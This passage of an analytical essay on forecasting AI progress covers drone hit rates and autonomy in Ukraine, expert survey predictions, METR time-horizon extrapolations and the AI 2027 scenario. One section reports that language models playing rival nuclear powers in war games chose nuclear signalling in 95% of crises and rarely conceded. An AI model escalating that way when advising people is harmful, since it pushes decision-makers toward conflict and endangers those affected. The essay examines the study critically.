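In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, drone operator Jajcay (2025) counted the results of his team's flights with remotely piloted drones over six months. Of these, 43% hit the target and exploded, while enemy jamming brought down 31%. Friendly jamming and interference from other drones each stopped about 3% more. If those 37% had hit as often as the other flights, the overall rate would have been 43/63, or 68%. This rough estimate is close to CSIS's lower figure, which makes a rate of 70% plausible, but the improvement is only 1.6-fold.

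Jajcay's 43% also depends on what counts as an attempt, and falls to 20–30% if it includes missions that the team had to decline because of weather, faults or interference. Most of the targets had already been hit by another weapon, and only a single-digit percentage of missions were precision strikes that no other type of weapon could make. Better guidance would not have helped with fog or made these missions more useful.

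Even if CSIS's figures are right, the size of the improvement depends on how it is measured. Raising the hit rate from 15% to 75% multiplies hits by five, cuts misses by a factor of 3.4 and multiplies the odds of a hit by 17.

This guidance spread faster than it improved. By 2026, it was fairly standard on Ukraine's small attack drones, according to the Kyiv Independent, but it still used fairly simple machine vision and needed a pilot to choose the target.

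### Coordination, planning and judgment

A swarm in the strict sense is a group of drones that share information, make decisions and adapt together. CSIS found only small experiments with swarms in Ukraine. Dozens of machines took part in the 2024 ground operation, but human operators coordinated them. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports that Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, expects autonomous weapons to transform the battlefield by 2027. This is an experienced general's forecast rather than an extrapolation from measured performance.

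People still do much of the planning as well. An operator of one of Ukraine's long-range drones told CSIS that analysts prepare a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission. The drone can fly parts of the route by itself, but a person mainly controls the final approach.

Language models can draft plans and discuss strategy, so war games are an obvious way to test them. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In a result that drew headlines, the models chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises (King's College London, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post reports that the models sometimes reduced the violence but almost never made concessions, even when losing badly.

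The 95% figure means that at least one side made a nuclear threat or signal in 20 of the 21 games. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) distinguishes this from the actual use of nuclear weapons, but some headlines did not. Nuclear powers also make threats in real crises, sometimes to avoid a war, so a threat isn't necessarily a mistake. To find out whether the models are more aggressive than people, researchers would need human strategists to play the same games. The models also played each other, so one aggressive model could have provoked the other.

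Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that human strategists already use models for advice. A model's influence as an adviser depends on how much people trust it, which a war game between two models doesn't measure.

Judgments about whether an attack is lawful are even harder to score. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians and to refrain if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Experienced military lawyers can disagree about what is excessive, and no program can check who is right. METR's judgment tasks, such as scoring philosophical arguments, have the same difficulty. Without an agreed way to score these judgments, no one can tell whether machines are getting better at making them, let alone whether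 the improvement is exponential.

### The opponent's turn

METR tests improving AI models on fixed tasks, but in war, tasks get harder as capabilities improve. Skydio, an American drone maker, built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when forces in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little or no jamming. In Ukraine in 2022, Russian jamming cut the drones' communications and ruined their reputation. The X2 had not become any worse, but success in the earlier wars did not predict how it would perform in Ukraine. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to the country while developing a successor.

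The formula that describes an agent's chance of success at a task can also include an opponent. Suppose a drone hits 15% of the time, and each of five upgrades adds 0.6 to its log-odds of success. Against the original defences, its hit rate rises to 78%. If the defenders improve half as fast, it rises to 44%, and if they keep pace, it stays at 15%. Tests against fixed defences would show the same steady progress in all three cases.

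Actual hit rates go up and down, so a curve fitted to one period can be badly wrong about the next. Petriv reports in *Russia's Drone Strikes Triple in Effectiveness, Ukrainian Officials Warn* that about 5% of Russia's long-range drones reached their targets in the first quarter of 2025 and about 15% in the second. If the share had kept tripling every quarter, it would have reached an impossible 135% by the end of the year. Instead, Ukraine was intercepting 92% of Russia's Shahed-type drones in May 2026, according to Molloy, so at most about 8% got through. By then Russia was also building faster, jet-powered drones. Zoria (2026) reports in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* that Ukraine intercepted 55% of these in September, so up to 45% got through.

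Militaries can overcome a countermeasure without better AI. In March 2024, a Ukrainian expert identified Russian drones that trailed a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can interrupt, and Molloy reports that Ukraine had copied the idea within a week. Soldiers responded with shotguns. A drone on a cable can hit more often than a jammed one without being any more autonomous, so a rising hit rate doesn't necessarily mean the software has improved. Forces News describes another countermeasure, Russian units that hunt Ukrainian drone operators.

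One of Molloy's interviewees says that changes come weekly. At that pace, a controlled trial may be out of date before anyone publishes it, which partly explains why the evidence is so poor. The Australian Army Research Centre warns that people readily generalize from success with one system, an experience that is authentic but partial. Many sources also have an interest in the numbers they report, since manufacturers want orders and governments want to reassure their citizens or persuade their allies to send help. CSIS describes a guidance system whose makers say it can hit vehicles moving at 80 km/h, while Euromaidan Press reported that Ukraine's AI drones couldn't yet hit moving trucks. Both reports may be true, because they may describe different drones at different times.

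### Weapons that mostly miss

There is a good argument that military autonomy will arrive early despite all this, because an army can use a weapon at a success rate no hospital would accept. Russia's Shahed drones hit their targets less than 10% of the time, yet CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* rates them the most cost-effective munition in Russia's strike arsenal. Each drone costs an estimated $35,000, so one hit costs more than $350,000, which can still be less than the cost of a missile. The misses also help, because defenders use up ammunition on drones that would never have hit anything.

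The alternative to automation is also worse in war than in surgery. A surgical robot would replace a surgeon who nearly always succeeds, whereas a drone that loses its radio link will crash if it can't steer itself. Commanders therefore have a reason to adopt autonomy long before it is reliable, and a forecast of adoption based on when machines will reach 99% reliability could be years too late.

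This argument works for cheap, expendable weapons, but only when a miss wastes nothing but money. A hit rate counts a drone that lands in an empty field the same as one that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and kills its passengers. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain necessary in the medium term, because a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could make an error on the way and threaten civilians or its own side. Whether that danger delays autonomous weapons depends on how much the army using them cares about it. In Sudan, drone strikes caused more than 80% of 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report cited by Mother Jones. Some of those drones were semi-autonomous, but the total doesn't separate machine errors from human decisions.

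### More drones, same task

The clearest exponential growth in this war is in the number of machines. Molloy reports that Ukraine made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. (The study calls this an increase of 900 per cent, but it is 900-fold.)

| Quantity | Change | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Drones made in Ukraine per year | 5,000 (2022) to 4.5 million (2025) | 3.7 months |
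| Ukrainian long-range drones launched | 110 (January 2024) to 7,000 (March 2026) | 4.3 months |
| AI-guided share of drones Ukraine buys | 0.5% (2024) to 50% (estimated aim for 2025) | 1.8 months |

The first doubling time is almost the same as METR's latest figure of 3.6 months for software tasks, but the two are unrelated, because factories can make 900 times as many drones without any drone doing anything new. The last row is an estimate of Ukraine's aims that CSIS's Kateryna Bondar gave Breaking Defense (2025), and even that is about buying more of a guidance system that already worked.

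Growth in production has probably slowed already. CSIS estimates that Ukraine produced nearly 2 million drones in 2024. By that estimate, output doubled every 2.8 months from 2022 to 2024 and about every ten months from 2024 to 2025. The 2024 total includes other types of drone, so the real slowdown is somewhat smaller. Long-range launches have grown about 64-fold since January 2024. However, only about 10% of the attacking drones reach their targets when they saturate or break through Russian air defences, according to a study summarised in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*.

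Political decisions also affect adoption. In September 2026, the US defence secretary announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply robotic systems across the armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. In November, a UN conference agreed to start working out possible rules for autonomous weapons by 2028, but WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* notes that the conference did not decide whether the rules will be binding.

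Better machines could even reduce the number that armies need. CSIS estimates that one or two guided drones can often hit a target that used to take eight or nine drones. If Ukraine hit the same number of targets, it could then use less than a quarter as many drones, and production would fall while the weapons became more capable.

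## How earlier forecasts turned out

In May and June 2016, 352 machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks and several whole jobs, including surgery and folding laundry. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They pointed out that many of the predicted dates fell within the next ten years, which are now over, and that checking those predictions would show how reliable the experts were.

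### Laundry by 2022, surgery by 2053

The laundry task was to "fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The combined forecast of the 30 researchers who got this question put a 50% chance on machines doing this within 5.6 years, by around the start of 2022. The forecast for automating surgeons' work reached 50% in 2053. A job counted as automatable once machines could do it "better and more cheaply than human workers".

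The forecast that robots would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee is nearly five years overdue because robots are still too slow. SpeedFolding needed at least 90 seconds per garment in 2022, and Memo's median in 2026 was over two minutes, while a practised shop assistant folds a shirt in a fraction of that time. Memo's 99.1% success rate may meet the forecast's standard for quality.

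The researchers predicted when the task would be feasible, which may be earlier than when someone does it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. But several well-funded companies have worked on laundry for longer than that, and their robots are still slow.

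Later surveys gave later dates for the laundry task. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in 2019, 16 researchers gave a median chance of 55% that robots would manage it within ten years. The expected wait had grown from under six years to about nine, although both groups were small. In 2023 robots had still not managed the task, and researchers expected them to do so within ten years.

It is too early to judge the 2053 forecast for surgeons. Researchers who had gone to university in Asia expected automation after 31 years, compared with 41 years for those who had studied in North America and 46 for those who had studied in Europe.

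The wording of the questions matters even more. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when AI would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Answers from those asked for the year when this would reach a given probability implied a 50% chance within 17 years, while answers from those asked for the probability by a given year implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks moved the combined date from 2047 to 2116. A single date from such a survey can easily be wrong by decades even if nothing unexpected happens in AI.

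### Code, essays and theorems

The 2016 forecasts for language and simple programming were quite good, while those for mathematics were far too slow.

| Task in the 2016 survey | Even odds by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as an untranslator-trained bilingual person | 2024 | roughly on time |
| Write simple algorithms in Python, such as sorting a list | 2024 | about two years early |
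| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | about three years early |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | more than 20 years early |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | at least partly achieved in 2026 |

The scores for Python and essays are based on treating ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, as the first system to do these tasks well enough. With a stricter standard for essays, the first might instead be GPT-4, released a few months later, but this would change the scores little.

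The last milestone is harder to judge, because its wording also requires AI to choose the theorems and to work routinely without help. Ajeya Cotra had similar trouble judging her own January 2026 forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), after AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided in the summer that she had been wrong, but then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

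In 2023, researchers still expected slow progress in mathematics. They estimated that machines would take 27 years to solve long-standing open problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

Survey respondents had become more optimistic about AI in general by 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the expected dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, for an average shift of one year earlier. Since a year had also passed, the average remaining wait shrank by two years. The expected date for AI that outperforms people at every task moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 rounds, but then moved to 2047 in the 2023 round.

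### Forecasts from METR's trend

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research thought AI might improve very fast that year, perhaps reaching an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, almost two doublings short. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

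That rate was too slow. GPT-5 had a horizon of three and a half hours on METR's enlarged suite, and doubling that every 170 days gives about 18 hours by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, had a horizon of about 40 hours. Greenblatt had overestimated progress in 2025 and, after correcting for that, underestimated it in 2026.

On 14 January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast what it would be by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 because progress might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40 (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). METR then measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra noted that, of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once. By March she found it implausible that agents would still fail half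 of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon is already at the 80th percentile of Cotra's original forecast. But her revised guess may be slightly too high, because the horizon will be about 80 hours at the end of December if it doubles every 3.6 months from September. Neither forecast can be scored precisely because METR changed its tasks in November, and Cotra had doubted that anyone could measure such long horizons by then.

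Lee extrapolated more cautiously in April. Assuming that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every six or seven months, he expected it to complete week-long tasks some time in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028. AI reached week-long tasks in 2026.

### The AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes a scenario in which AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027 and develops into superintelligence by the end of that year. It includes many figures that readers could check later, and the project graded the first batch itself in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

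A review of the AI 2027 scenario concluded that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with a forecast of 85%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, four months later than the leading company in the scenario did. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

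The 65% figure gives equal weight to each category of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The score for time horizons is even less certain. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the forecasting model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line in the published graph, which contained an error.

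The project's forecasts have since moved in both directions. In December 2025, the *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's earlier models had. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo then moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again.

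The largest change followed METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. Zvi quotes Eli Lifland, a co-author of the update, whose median forecast for an AI that can take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027. He and his co-authors all now think this will likely happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

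Several people shortened their forecasts in the same month, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they were mainly reacting to one report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the forecasters as a small community and quotes a sceptic who said the redacted report "is missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs much more and better evidence.

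Lifland calculates that, if METR is right, AI's speedup of AI research is about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The length of tasks AI can complete, however, is behind the scenario. At the scenario's speed, the 80% time horizon would reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is about 10 hours, if it is a quarter of the model's 50% horizon, as Claude Mythos Preview's was. That is 3.6 doublings short, or 13 months at METR's latest rate. By Naam's figures, the shortfall is larger on real work inside OpenAI.

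### Driverless cars and Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Executives were far too optimistic about driverless cars. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 dated predictions that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of the dates had passed by the end of 2025, and Brooks judged that none of the 20 predictions had come true. In October 2025, Tesla's chief executive said the company's robotaxi fleet in Austin would grow to 500 cars that year, but by November the plan was to double a fleet of about 30.

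Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every year since. He considers them fairly accurate and, if anything, a little too optimistic, although many readers had thought him a pessimist. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5%.

Most of his predictions have the form "no earlier than" a certain year, which makes them easier to get right, because they count as correct even if the machine arrives decades after that year or never. His record is good evidence that the executives' dates were too early, but little evidence of how well he can predict when something will happen.

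Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He acknowledges that Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by the end of 2024, eight years early. He doesn't count his prediction as wrong, because remote workers help the cars when they get stuck and the cars don't always stop exactly where a passenger wants.

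Brooks had also predicted that such services would not operate in 50 large US cities before 2028. In mid-2026, he judged this prediction by a looser standard. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) agreed to count services with remote helpers, but still declared the prediction safe because Waymo was aiming for only ten cities by the end of 2026. If the same rule applied to his 2032 prediction, only the restrictions on pick-up and drop-off points would keep it from being wrong.

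A bet avoids some of these problems because the other side has a reason to dispute the result. In 2010, Lee made a bet with his friend Ryan Avent about autonomous vehicles. It came due in March 2026, and Lee won.

### Too slow for software, too fast for robots?

These cases suggest that recent forecasts have underestimated progress on digital tasks and overestimated it on physical ones. Brooks's predictions fit this pattern. In his 2018 essay *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, Brooks said he was "supremely confident" that no AI would meet the requirements for an MIT degree, which include a swimming test, within fifty years. Eight years later, AI is proving research-level theorems, so the academic part of that forecast looks badly wrong. He also wrote in the essay that robots had made very little progress with fabrics, and his scepticism about robots has held up much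 better.

Benchmark designers have also underestimated digital progress. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI systems take months to master tests meant to challenge them for years.

But forecasters did not consistently underestimate progress on digital tasks, even over the last two years. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people's predictions of benchmark results for the end of 2025.

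| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer chores) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

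Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The forecasters were unusually bullish, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. A more typical group might have guessed lower, but even this group underestimated revenue by almost half. Cotra, who came third, writes on Planned Obsolescence that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. In earlier decades, forecasts for thinking machines were often too optimistic. In 1978, Moravec argued that electronics could close a millionfold gap between computers and the brain in ten years.

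Physical technology has exceptions too. Waymo opened in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, as promised. Brooks was surprised by the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. The total rose from 46 at the start of 2018 to 582 at the start of 2026, growing by about 38% a year and doubling roughly every two years.

Part of the apparent pattern may come from who made the forecasts. The executives who announced driverless cars were selling cars or raising money, whereas the researchers in the 2016 survey had no commercial interest in predicting that AI would write essays by 2026. A fairer comparison would use physical and digital forecasts from the same people. The 2016 survey includes both, and AI missed the forecast date for laundry but beat the dates for code and essays. However, laundry is only one physical task.

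The standard of success also differs. A language model passes a benchmark by answering its questions correctly, but a driverless taxi has to carry paying passengers safely through a city. Brooks thinks people often confuse the speed of research with the speed of large-scale deployment. Forecasts about cars would have been much more accurate if forecasters had promised only a demonstration on a few quiet streets.

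People also remember spectacular forecasts better than ordinary ones. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, avoids this by grading every prediction it makes. Of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, 33 (48%) came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. That record is less striking than the executives' zero out of 18. It can't be compared directly with other records, because forecasters can raise their success rate by making safer predictions.

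The pattern is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of dates announced by robot companies, but it is too irregular to support a fixed correction, such as adding ten years to every forecast about surgery.

### Two years from the same starting point

Forecasters who extrapolate METR's trend can reach very different answers depending on which doubling time they use. Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours in May 2026. From there, a forecaster could reasonably use either the seven-month doubling time from METR's original paper, which covers six years of data, or the latest estimate of 3.6 months, which reflects how AI companies work now.

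| Time after the measurement | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 52 hours | 161 hours | 3 |
| 2 years | 172 hours | 1,625 hours | 9 |
| 3 years | 565 hours | 16,384 hours | 29 |

After two years, the slower rate gives a forecast of about a month of full-time work, and the faster one about nine months. An error in the starting value would change both forecasts by the same factor, but the effect of an error in the doubling time grows each year.

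Cotra faced the same choice in January. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes in November 2025. Starting from there, a seven-month doubling time gives about 19 hours at the end of 2026, and a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 65. Her range of 15 to 40 hours included only the first figure. Nobody had yet measured a doubling time of 3.6 months, but METR published an estimate of 131 days in January for models released since 2023. That rate gives 43 hours, just above her 80th percentile.
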